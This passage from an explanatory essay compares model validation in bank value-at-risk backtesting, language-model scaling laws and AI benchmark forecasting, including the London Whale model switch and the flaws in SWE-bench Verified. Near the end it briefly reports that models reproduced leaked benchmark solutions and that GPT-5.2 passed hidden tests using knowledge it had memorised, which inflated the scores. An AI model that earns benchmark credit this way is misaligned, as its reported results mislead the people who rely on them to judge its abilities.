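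The result also depends on what counts as a day's profit or loss. Banks earn fees from trading, which the forecast does not include. Suppose a bank forecasts a loss of $50 million, its positions lose $55 million, and it earns $8 million in fees. The reported loss is $47 million, so the breach is not counted. The newer rules require two counts, one based on actual results and one on what the previous evening's positions would have gained or lost if the bank had held them unchanged. Both exclude fees and commissions, and the higher count determines the zone.

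### Too cautious in calm markets and too slow in a crisis

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) compared the forecasts of six large American banks with their daily results, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The banks had 16 breaches, while correct models would have produced about 36. At four banks, the average forecast was at least 1.6 times the actual cutoff for the worst 1% of days, and at one it was more than three times the cutoff.

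But the loss forecasts were too low when markets became volatile. Fourteen of the 16 breaches occurred between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. At three banks, the average breach exceeded the forecast by more than two standard deviations of the bank's daily results.

The Basel count would have missed most of this. Five of the six banks had three breaches or fewer over the whole period, so they would have stayed in the green zone in any 250 days, including during the crisis. A total doesn't show whether breaches are bunched together, so statisticians also test whether a breach on one day makes a breach on the next more likely. Two of the six banks failed that test.

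Berkowitz and O'Brien also built a much simpler model for each bank from nothing but its past daily results. It is a GARCH model, in which volatility depends on recent volatility and the latest surprise:

tomorrow's variance = a + b × today's variance + c × (today's surprise)²

loss forecast = 2.33 × tomorrow's standard deviation − expected profit

The simple GARCH model's forecast rises the day after a large surprise. At four of the five banks that had breaches, it was 80% to 250% higher during the crisis than in the three months before, while the banks' own forecasts ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher. The GARCH model required less capital on average and had about the right number of breaches, although some were still bunched together.

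On the tolerance criterion, a GARCH model with no information about a bank's positions did at least as well as models that track tens of thousands of them. But it can't predict how the risk would change if the bank sold half of its bonds. The banks' models can estimate that change, although a good breach count would not show that the estimate is right. As with Models A and B, the model that better forecasts a continuing series may be useless for predicting the effect of a decision.

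The forecasts may have been too cautious because the banks compared forecasts without fees against results with fees, and because some added up separate forecasts for different kinds of trading as if all the worst losses would come on the same day. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, also blamed the supervisors' penalties, which apply only when forecasts are too low. But these penalties can't easily explain forecasts two or three times too high, because doubling the forecast doubles the capital a bank needs, while even a red result adds only a third.

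The same pattern returned on a larger scale in the financial crisis. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) covers five large American banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Over the whole period, the breach rate was statistically consistent with 1% at four of the five. But almost all the breaches came after May 2007. From then on, three banks had breaches on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. Before the crisis, forecasts were about twice as high as necessary. A longer record makes the count a more powerful test when breaches are independent, but here it made the models look better than they were because the two errors offset each other in the long-run average.

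Three of the five banks used historical simulation, which is slow to adapt. Suppose a bank's forecast is the eighth-worst loss of the past 750 days, and markets suddenly become so volatile that every new loss beyond the forecast is worse than any loss from before the change. After the first such loss, the forecast rises only to the old seventh-worst. The bank has eight breaches before its forecast reflects any of the new losses.

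The Basel count eventually reacts to such a crisis. A breach rate of 5% means 12 or 13 breaches a year, which puts the bank in the red zone. But the bank then has to raise the extra capital after the losses, when it is least able to. The Basel Committee accepts that an accurate model can have ten breaches if the whole market changes abruptly, because the breaches may all have one cause, but it allows supervisors to waive the automatic penalty only in the most extraordinary circumstances.

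Forecasters of AI capabilities have far fewer results to count. Suppose a forecaster publishes ranges for ten benchmark scores and claims that each has an 80% chance of containing the true score. If the claim is correct, three or fewer scores will fall outside their ranges 88% of the time. If each range really has only a 60% chance of containing the true score, three or fewer will still fall outside 38% of the time, so the test is about as weak as the Basel count. The test is probably weaker in practice, because one unexpectedly good AI system could push all ten scores out of their ranges at once.

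### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on the "London Whale" trades in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank also had internal limits on value at risk. Exceeding one of these limits means that the forecast is higher than the bank allows, while a Basel breach means that the loss was higher than the forecast. A model that gives lower forecasts therefore makes the bank less likely to exceed its internal limits but more likely to have Basel breaches.

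According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a case study of the bank's risk limits, the unit that held the positions exceeded its value-at-risk limit on four consecutive days in January 2012. On 30 January it switched to a new model, which appeared to immediately halve value at risk. The bank later found that it had implemented the new model badly and went back to the old one. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's task force blamed operational errors in the model for masking the losses.

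It takes time for a breach count to reveal such an error. If the old forecast was right and results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed half of that forecast on about 12% of days. That is about five breaches in two months, compared with an average of fewer than one under a correct forecast. The bank's positions can grow a lot in that time.

The count also depends on the bank reporting its losses accurately, because an understated loss may not register as a breach. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013), an article on a US Senate investigation, reports that managers pressed traders to understate losses by about $660 million over several months. The London office also broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers up to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved the change of model.

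The bank could have made a different check on the first day by running both models on the same positions. This would have shown that the change of model, not a sale of risky positions, had halved the forecast. Like EPA's comparisons of successive versions of CMAQ, the check wouldn't have shown which model was right, but the bank would have had to explain the difference before relying on the lower figure.

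### Comparing the risk model with the trading desk

The newer Basel rules add a profit-and-loss attribution test for each trading desk, a group of traders who deal in similar products. A desk usually has its own detailed pricing system, while the bank's risk model uses a simplified one that may leave out some factors that affect prices. The test measures how much this simplification matters.

At the end of each day, the bank takes the positions the desk held the evening before and values them at the new market prices, once with the desk's pricing system and once with the risk model's. Both calculations leave out any trading during the day. After 250 days, the bank has two lists of daily profits and losses, which it compares using two statistics.

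| Statistic | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | above 0.80 | below 0.70 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | below 0.09 | above 0.12 |

For the Spearman correlation, the bank ranks the days in each list from worst to best and measures how well the rankings agree. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, it picks a profit or loss, finds the share of days at or below that amount in each list, and takes the difference. The statistic is the largest difference for any amount. With 250 days, a value of 0.09 is a difference of between 22 and 23 days.

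A desk is green if it meets both green thresholds, red if it misses either red one, and amber otherwise. A red desk must calculate its capital requirements with the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model. So must any desk with more than 12 breaches in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level.

The two statistics catch different errors. If the risk model showed half of every gain and loss, the rank correlation would be perfect, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be about 0.16, in the red zone, for results that follow a bell curve. The correlation would be poor if the model had the right gains and losses on the wrong days, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be zero.

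Smaller errors can still pass. Suppose the risk model shows only three-quarters of every gain and loss. The correlation is again perfect and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is about 0.07, so the desk is rated green. Its value at risk would be a quarter too low, and losses would exceed it on about 4% of days, but the desk would still have about an 80% chance of staying within the limit of 12 breaches. If the whole bank had the same error, the bank-wide count would probably reveal it, since a model that covers 96% of days has less than a 3% chance of a green result.

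The attribution test is partly a response criterion. It holds positions fixed and checks whether the modelled value changes by about the right amount when market prices change. It also separates two sources of error, much as Hausfather and colleagues did when they scored climate projections using the forcing that occurred. Both of the test's calculations use the day's real market movements, so a model can't fail because its estimate of how likely those movements were was wrong. A model that responded correctly to prices but badly underestimated volatility in 2007 could therefore have passed.

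Hundreds of prices move together each day, so the test never changes one input at a time, and errors in the response to different prices can cancel. The test also covers only movements that occurred during the year, which may not include anything like a crisis. The response treated as correct comes from the desk's pricing system, which is itself a model. If both systems misprice a rarely traded contract in the same way, the test will not detect the error. British transport modellers face a similar problem when they judge a detailed response against the results of other models.

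A revised version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* gives 1 January 2023 as the start date for the test, but the Committee's standards bind banks only once national or regional authorities adopt them. The European Union has adopted both statistics in a regulation published on EUR-Lex.

### New American guidance in 2026

The breach count and the attribution test cover trading risk, but banks also use models for other purposes, such as deciding who gets a loan and detecting money laundering. From 2011, the main American guidance on all such models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks.

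The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes outcomes analysis, which includes backtesting, as comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds, with no common number like Basel's five breaches. If errors are large or persistent, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The depth of testing varies with the model's purpose and how much depends on it, as it does under the drug regulators' M15 guideline.

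The guidance doesn't mention sensitivity analysis by name. The closest it comes is to suggest that development tests may include comparing alternative assumptions and methods. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely and collect plenty of evidence on whether its model matches outcomes, but little on how the model responds when an input changes.

Banks can also use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, provided they pay more attention to its limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use. This is sensible when markets change suddenly and the old model no longer works. But JPMorgan's traders urgently needed a new model in January 2012 because the old one showed too much risk, so a bank also has to consider who benefits from using a new model early.

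The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act on violations of the law and on unsafe practices caused by poor model management. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They attribute the change to their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They want banks to match their effort to the risk of each model. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that its guidance didn't require them to validate their models every year.

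With this flexibility, a bank can avoid spending months on a model that hardly affects any decision. It also makes it harder for a supervisor, or the bank's own validation team, to stop the use of a badly tested model. Under voluntary guidance, the supervisor has to show that the practice is unsafe, not just that it falls short of a published standard.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces material such as text and code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the regulators consider both new and fast-changing. Other AI models are still covered. The regulators expect banks to use their existing risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need. The OCC announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

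## Scaling laws: a good fit with the wrong advice on model size

Before spending months training a large language model, a developer uses a statistical model called a scaling law to predict how well the language model will do and to decide how big to make it. From 2020 to 2022, leading developers made their models too big, partly because they relied on a scaling law that fitted its data almost perfectly but overestimated the best model size.

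### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its training error, called the loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the loss as

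L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and α set how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how fast that part shrinks as N grows.
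- B and β do the same for limited data.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, C, doubling the parameters (N) halves the data (D). According to the formula, the ideal N grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

The next table uses the values that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated from Hoffmann's data: E = 1.8172, A = 482, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085 and β = 0.3658. All four designs use the same budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations. The last column gives the share of that budget that a model of the ideal size would need to reach the same loss.

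| Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Budget needed at the ideal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 2,450 billion | 1.977 | 88% |
| 73 billion (ideal) | 1,340 billion | 1.974 | 100% |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.992 | 53% |
| 800 billion | 120 billion | 2.035 | 16% |

A model nearly four times the optimal size has a loss less than 1% above the minimum, yet it wastes almost half of the computing power. So a scaling law can predict losses to within 1% and still lead developers to choose a very bad model size. The size it implies depends on how the loss changes when a developer trades parameters for data.

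### Kaplan's advice

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss fell along nearly straight lines on logarithmic scales as model size, data or compute increased. Some trends spanned more than six orders of magnitude, and the team saw no deviation at the upper end. They concluded that the ideal number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is the training compute, and that "big models may be more important than big data". Hoffmann's team later put the exponent at about 0.5.

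| With 1,000 times the computing power | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (exponent 0.73) | 155 times more | 6.5 times more |
| Hoffmann (exponent 0.5) | 32 times more | 32 times more |

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory to explain the laws, which made it hard to say when anyone could trust them. They also showed that two of their equations contradict each other at 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, so the laws had to fail at or before that point. They thought that point was still many orders of magnitude away, but within two years DeepMind trained its Gopher model with about 6 × 10²³ operations.

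Developers meanwhile built larger models without adding much data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one series of experiments, they trained models of many sizes with the same amount of compute and found which size had the lowest loss. They did this for nine amounts of compute and plotted how the best size grew. This is a response test because it directly shows how loss changes when a developer makes a model larger and cuts its training data to keep compute the same.

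Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model trained with Gopher's compute budget should have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained one with 70 billion, called Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1,400 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
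| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla scored lower than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects and four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also takes much less compute to run, because it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher is an imperfect test of Kaplan's advice. Chinchilla had a better training algorithm and a slightly different mix of data, and it used about 17% more computation by the 6 × N × D rule. Gopher was also smaller than Kaplan's formula recommends for a budget of that size, which is roughly 500 to 800 billion parameters, depending on how many tokens the model processes between updates. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that hardware constraints usually led researchers to train smaller models for longer than the formula recommended.

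Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller, fairer experiment. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the recommended model size was 4.7 billion parameters under Kaplan's advice and 2.9 billion under Hoffmann's. They trained a model close to each size with the same settings, and the smaller one did better.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's was equivalent to having 1.75 times the computing power for models on the scale of GPT-2 (2019), and four times for models on the scale of PaLM (540 billion parameters). Kaplan's rule wastes a larger share of computing power at larger scales because the two rules have different exponents, so the model sizes they recommend move further apart.

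### Where the wrong exponent came from

Kaplan's team had varied both model size and data in experiments, so their exponent of 0.73 was a measured response. They measured it wrongly, in ways that mainly affected small models, so a lack of response tests doesn't fully explain their error.

One error came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in a language model's vocabulary, because the trends were much cleaner without it. The omission hardly matters in large models, but it does in small ones. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) fitted an approximation to Hoffmann's models in which the table makes up about 5% of a model with a billion other parameters, half of one with ten million, and 96% of one with 100,000. From the smallest of these models to the largest, Kaplan's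 count rises 10,000-fold, while the true total rises about 450-fold.

Pearce and Song tested this explanation with a simulation. They generated artificial training runs from Hoffmann's formula, in which the exponent is about 0.5, then analysed them as Kaplan had, using his range of model sizes and excluding embedding parameters, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. When embeddings are excluded, the relation between model size and budget isn't a power law, but it looks like one over a limited range. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

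In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's method with real training runs and then made corrections one at a time. The table gives their results on one of two datasets. Each row keeps the corrections above it unless stated. R² is the share of the variation in the best model size that the fitted line explains.

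| Correction | Exponent | R² | Growth in parameters for 1,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's method) | 0.835 | 0.999 | 320 times |
| Count the output layer | 0.706 | 0.998 | 131 times |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.993 | 64 times |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 | 52 times |
| Tune the training settings (without decay) | 0.497 | 0.997 | 31 times |

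The line with the worst exponent has the highest R². All five lines fit superbly, so no test of fit could have picked out the right one. (The first exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw result was 0.88, which his team lowered after estimating the effect of smaller batches.)

The output layer, which turns the model's calculations into a prediction, is about as large as the embedding table. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation it requires, and so understated the computing power for the smallest models by up to 90%.

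During the warm-up at the start of training, the developer gradually raises the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Kaplan's team used the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models should have finished training before the warm-up ended. They needed extra data to get past it, so the best amount of data appeared to start large at small budgets and grow slowly as budgets increased. The team also used the same batch size, the number of tokens between updates, for every model, and it was too large for small ones. A competent developer would have changed both settings with the size of the model.

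Hoffmann and colleagues were right about model size, but their explanation for Kaplan's error was largely wrong. They suspected that the error came from the learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction of the learning rate later in training. Porian's team found that correcting the decay moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and that they could reach 0.5 without any decay.

Porian and colleagues also found that the errors in Kaplan's method nearly cancelled on a graph of loss against computing power. The long warm-up and large batches made the loss of small models too high, while leaving the output layer out of the calculation understated the computing power they used. As a result, the curve from Kaplan's method almost coincided with the fully corrected one. A developer could have checked that curve, found it accurate and still built a model of the wrong size.

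Applying the tolerance criterion to compute budgets beyond those used in the fit would have helped. When Porian's team extended the loss curves this way, the curve from the tuned runs predicted loss well, but the others predicted it poorly. The team also trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the largest budget in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted trend.

### An error in Hoffmann's own fit

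Hoffmann's team estimated the exponent in three ways. Two found the best models directly and gave 0.50 and 0.49. The third fitted the full formula to all the runs and gave 0.46, which the team considered close enough to support the same conclusion.

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the runs from a graph in Hoffmann's paper, fitted the formula again and got 0.51. One of the original team's leaders confirmed that the results differed because the original program that searched for the best values had averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made it stop too early. Hoffmann's paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

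For Chinchilla, the two unrounded formulas, which give 0.46 and 0.51, predict losses of 1.92 and 1.97, less than 3% apart. But Hoffmann's fitted formula implies an optimum of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided the wrong ratio because their other two methods were sound and they chose a model size at the upper end of their range.

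The published range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that it would take about 600,000 training runs to justify a range that small. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data independently and found a range more than forty times as wide, centred on about 0.50.

### Predicting the loss of GPT-4

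Scaling laws have also passed a demanding test of the tolerance criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the final loss of GPT-4 on a collection of its own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a curve of the form

L = a × C^b + c

to smaller models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Here c is the loss that remains however large the budget, and b is negative. The company made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run. In its graph, GPT-4's loss lies on the curve.

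Extrapolating 10,000-fold is impressive, and such a forecast is useful to a company about to spend a lot of money on a training run. A final loss well above the curve would have suggested that something had gone wrong.

OpenAI disclosed its prediction method, the form of the curve and the graph, but didn't give a figure for the error in the text. It also withheld GPT-4's size, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the prediction or check how many alternatives the company tried.

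The test also covered only one use of the curve, which was continuing a trend. The curve's only input is computing power, and the smaller models were trained by the same method as GPT-4. A company that made all its models too large by a consistent rule could have predicted the loss of the next one just as well.

### From training loss to performance on tasks

Loss is a surrogate endpoint, like the extra heartbeats in the heart-drug trial. Developers mainly want to know whether a model with a lower loss will write better programs or answer more questions correctly.

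OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. OpenAI's graph shows that the forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The company reports that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

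Excluding the hardest problems was understandable, because small models that never solve a problem give no trend to extrapolate. But a new ability would also first appear on those problems.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on predicting task performance from loss and found a close fit to a straight line, after suitable transformations, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. The other 61% may still be predictable, because performance might follow a regular curve of another shape, but a developer can't assume that the next task will be among the 39%.

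Part of the explanation may be the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and others showing that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar capabilities, even when they differ in size and design. In the language of drug trials, loss is a good surrogate for capability under some treatments, such as making the model larger, but a poor one under others, such as changing the data. A developer who adds more program code to the training data can't rely on the old relation between loss and programming ability.

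Researchers have since tried several ways to improve the predictions:

- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) leaves out the loss and relates computing power directly to the logarithm of accuracy. The simplest version of its law holds the number of tokens per parameter fixed.
- *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of text supplied with each question. Its fits carried over well to models left out of the fitting, whose training compute spanned three orders of magnitude.
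- *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with problems too hard for small models by giving them hints of varying strength. The researchers fit one curve to the smallest models at all hint levels, then use it to predict how larger models will do without hints.
- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from the progress of many public models. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points of accuracy on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

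An average error of two points is small enough for many planning decisions, and the neural network also worked on model families it had not been trained on. But it uses a model's accuracy from earlier in training, so its task is easier than forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet. Lucas described economic forecasters who similarly stayed accurate by continually correcting their equations. An average over 66 tasks can also hide large errors on the few that matter for safety.

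### Response tests at small scale

Unlike transport and climate modellers, AI developers can run their own experiments, at least at small scale. They can train dozens of small models, change one input at a time and measure the response.

Porian and colleagues showed how little computing power this can take. Their final experiment, including the search for good settings, used less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's. They extrapolated more than 20,000-fold from the largest budget in their fit, and their predicted ideal size for Chinchilla's budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. They knew what answer to expect, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast. But most of their corrections also lowered the loss of small models, so a careful team could have found them in 2020 without knowing the answer.

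Experiments help only if they vary the inputs separately. A developer might train every small model at the recommended ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Size and data then always rise together, which creates the same identification problem as with Models A and B. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs with this weakness and tested them on runs with other ratios. The average R² was 0.78 for Hoffmann's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's.

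A more flexible formula still needs to be fitted to a wide range of runs. On one large set of runs in *Skaling* (2026), replacing Hoffmann's formula with a new one cut the error within the fitted range from 0.77 to 0.41, but far outside that range only from 2.46 to 2.32.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it was never meant to minimise the total cost of training and use. A company with millions of users pays far more to run a model of the size the rule recommends than to run a smaller one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore train small models on much more data than the rule suggests.

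The biggest limit is that nobody can repeat these experiments at full scale. The largest budget in Hoffmann's fixed-budget experiments was about a two-hundredth of Gopher's, so the team had to assume that the best model size would keep growing at the same rate at larger budgets. But their fits to the smallest, middle and largest runs gave different slopes, which suggested that the best models at very large budgets might be even smaller than predicted.

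Accurately predicting the loss of a larger run doesn't show that a scaling law gives the right model size either. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studies networks whose units communicate in pulses, reports a run with ten times the largest compute budget in the fit. The predicted loss was 2.74 and the measured loss was 2.76. That forecast is excellent by most standards, but its error of 0.02 is as large as the entire loss penalty in the earlier example for making a model nearly four times too large.

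A single large run therefore measures the loss at one model size, but not how the loss responds to a change in size. To measure that response, a developer would have to train a second model of a different size with the same budget. DeepMind did roughly that with Chinchilla, but only after training Gopher, and Hoffmann and colleagues had no comparable runs at sizes between the two.

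## Benchmark forecasts: comparing predicted scores with scores that depend on the test

Developers who predict a model's training loss also decide how to measure it, but people who forecast benchmark scores rarely control the measurement. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, but an AI system's score also depends on its tools, how long it may work, and whether the tasks have faults. The score can therefore change by 30 points or more without any change in the AI system.

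### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks at the beginning of 2026. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Cybench contains problems from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench contains open-ended research problems in machine learning.

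The team compared six forecasting methods. One-step methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a benchmark score. For the agent forecasts, the team used

release date → Elo rating → benchmark score

Elo ratings are based on people choosing the better of two models' answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of these comparisons. Using Elo as an intermediate step in forecasting benchmark scores helps because many models have ratings, but only a few have scores on a new benchmark. Release dates are public, so they are also easier to use than training compute, which companies often keep secret.

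Pimpale and colleagues backtested the forecasting methods on 38 models from the OpenLLM 2 leaderboard, which tests models on questions about subjects such as mathematics and science, not on long tasks with tools. The backtest is therefore only indirect evidence about agents. Because the chosen method's only input is the release date, it can't predict the effect of slower growth in computing power.

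For SWE-bench Verified, the team forecast that agents with little elicitation would score 54% and the best agents would score 87% on the same date. Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to get a system's best performance. The corresponding forecasts for Cybench were 55% and 66%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025, so the forecast errors are easy to calculate.

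| Benchmark | Forecast | Best score reached | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (best agents) | 87% | 80.9% | 6.1 points too high |
| Cybench (best agents) | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code and 1 matches that of human experts. The best score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, so the forecast predicted less than a quarter of the rise. The observed figure is uncertain because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

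Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for models that use more computing power while answering. The results for Cybench and RE-Bench fit that warning, but the result for SWE-bench Verified doesn't. None of these scores tests the forecasts for agents with little elicitation. The 80.9% score is 27 points above the 54% forecast for such agents, but most of that gap could come from the difference in elicitation.

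### How many points is a large miss?

Both percentage forecasts for the best agents fail with a tolerance of 5 points, but the one for SWE-bench Verified passes with a tolerance of 10. Epoch AI's article covers a larger set of forecasts, from a survey in which the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict scores for the end of 2025. In the table below, the odds are the number of successes per failure, and the last column is the larger odds divided by the smaller.

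| Survey's median forecast | Score reached | Miss | Within 5 points | Within 10 points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | no | yes | 1.7 |
| OSWorld, 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | no | no | 1.8 |
| Cybench, 62% | 82% | 20 | no | no | 2.8 |

The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, were wrong by nearly the same factor in odds, but only one was within 10 percentage points of the actual score. A given difference in points matters more near 0% or 100%. Improving from 50% to 55% cuts an agent's failures by a tenth, while improving from 94% to 99% cuts them by five sixths. Similarly, if the best agent scores 5% on a benchmark, a forecast of 1% is within 5 points even though the true success rate is five times the forecast.

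A tolerance of 10 points can accept a forecast of no progress. OpenAI's o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified when the survey was open. A forecast that this record would stand for a year would have been 9.2 points too low and still passed. Similarly, a drug model could pass the twofold rule by predicting no interaction. A forecast should therefore also have to beat simple alternatives, such as no change or a straight line through recent scores.

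Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld score of 66.3%, which was within 10 points of the median forecast, but later corrected it to 72.6%, which was more than 10 points away.

### What was wrong with SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) changes how to interpret the 6-point miss on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 problems, each taken from a bug that programmers had already fixed. An agent sees a description of the bug and changes the code, and its answer counts as correct if the changed code passes hidden tests.

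OpenAI examined the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem's tests look for a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.
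- The other 5.1% have various other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 found hard. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16.4% of the total. An agent that could solve only sound problems would score at most 83.6%, so it could not honestly reach the forecast of 87%. Epoch AI had doubted that flaws were keeping scores near 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

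Leaked answers raise scores. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the software's release notes.

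The forecast was 6 points above the published score, but these errors in the test make it hard to say whether the forecast was too high or too low, or by how much, as an estimate of the ability the score was supposed to measure. If a system with a score of 80.9% solved none of the 82 flawed problems, it solved about 97% of the sound ones. If 31 of its successes were on flawed problems, it solved about 89% of the sound ones. Both figures are above the forecast of 87%, but some of the successes on sound problems may also come from memory, and excluding those would lower the figures by an unknown amount.

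### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

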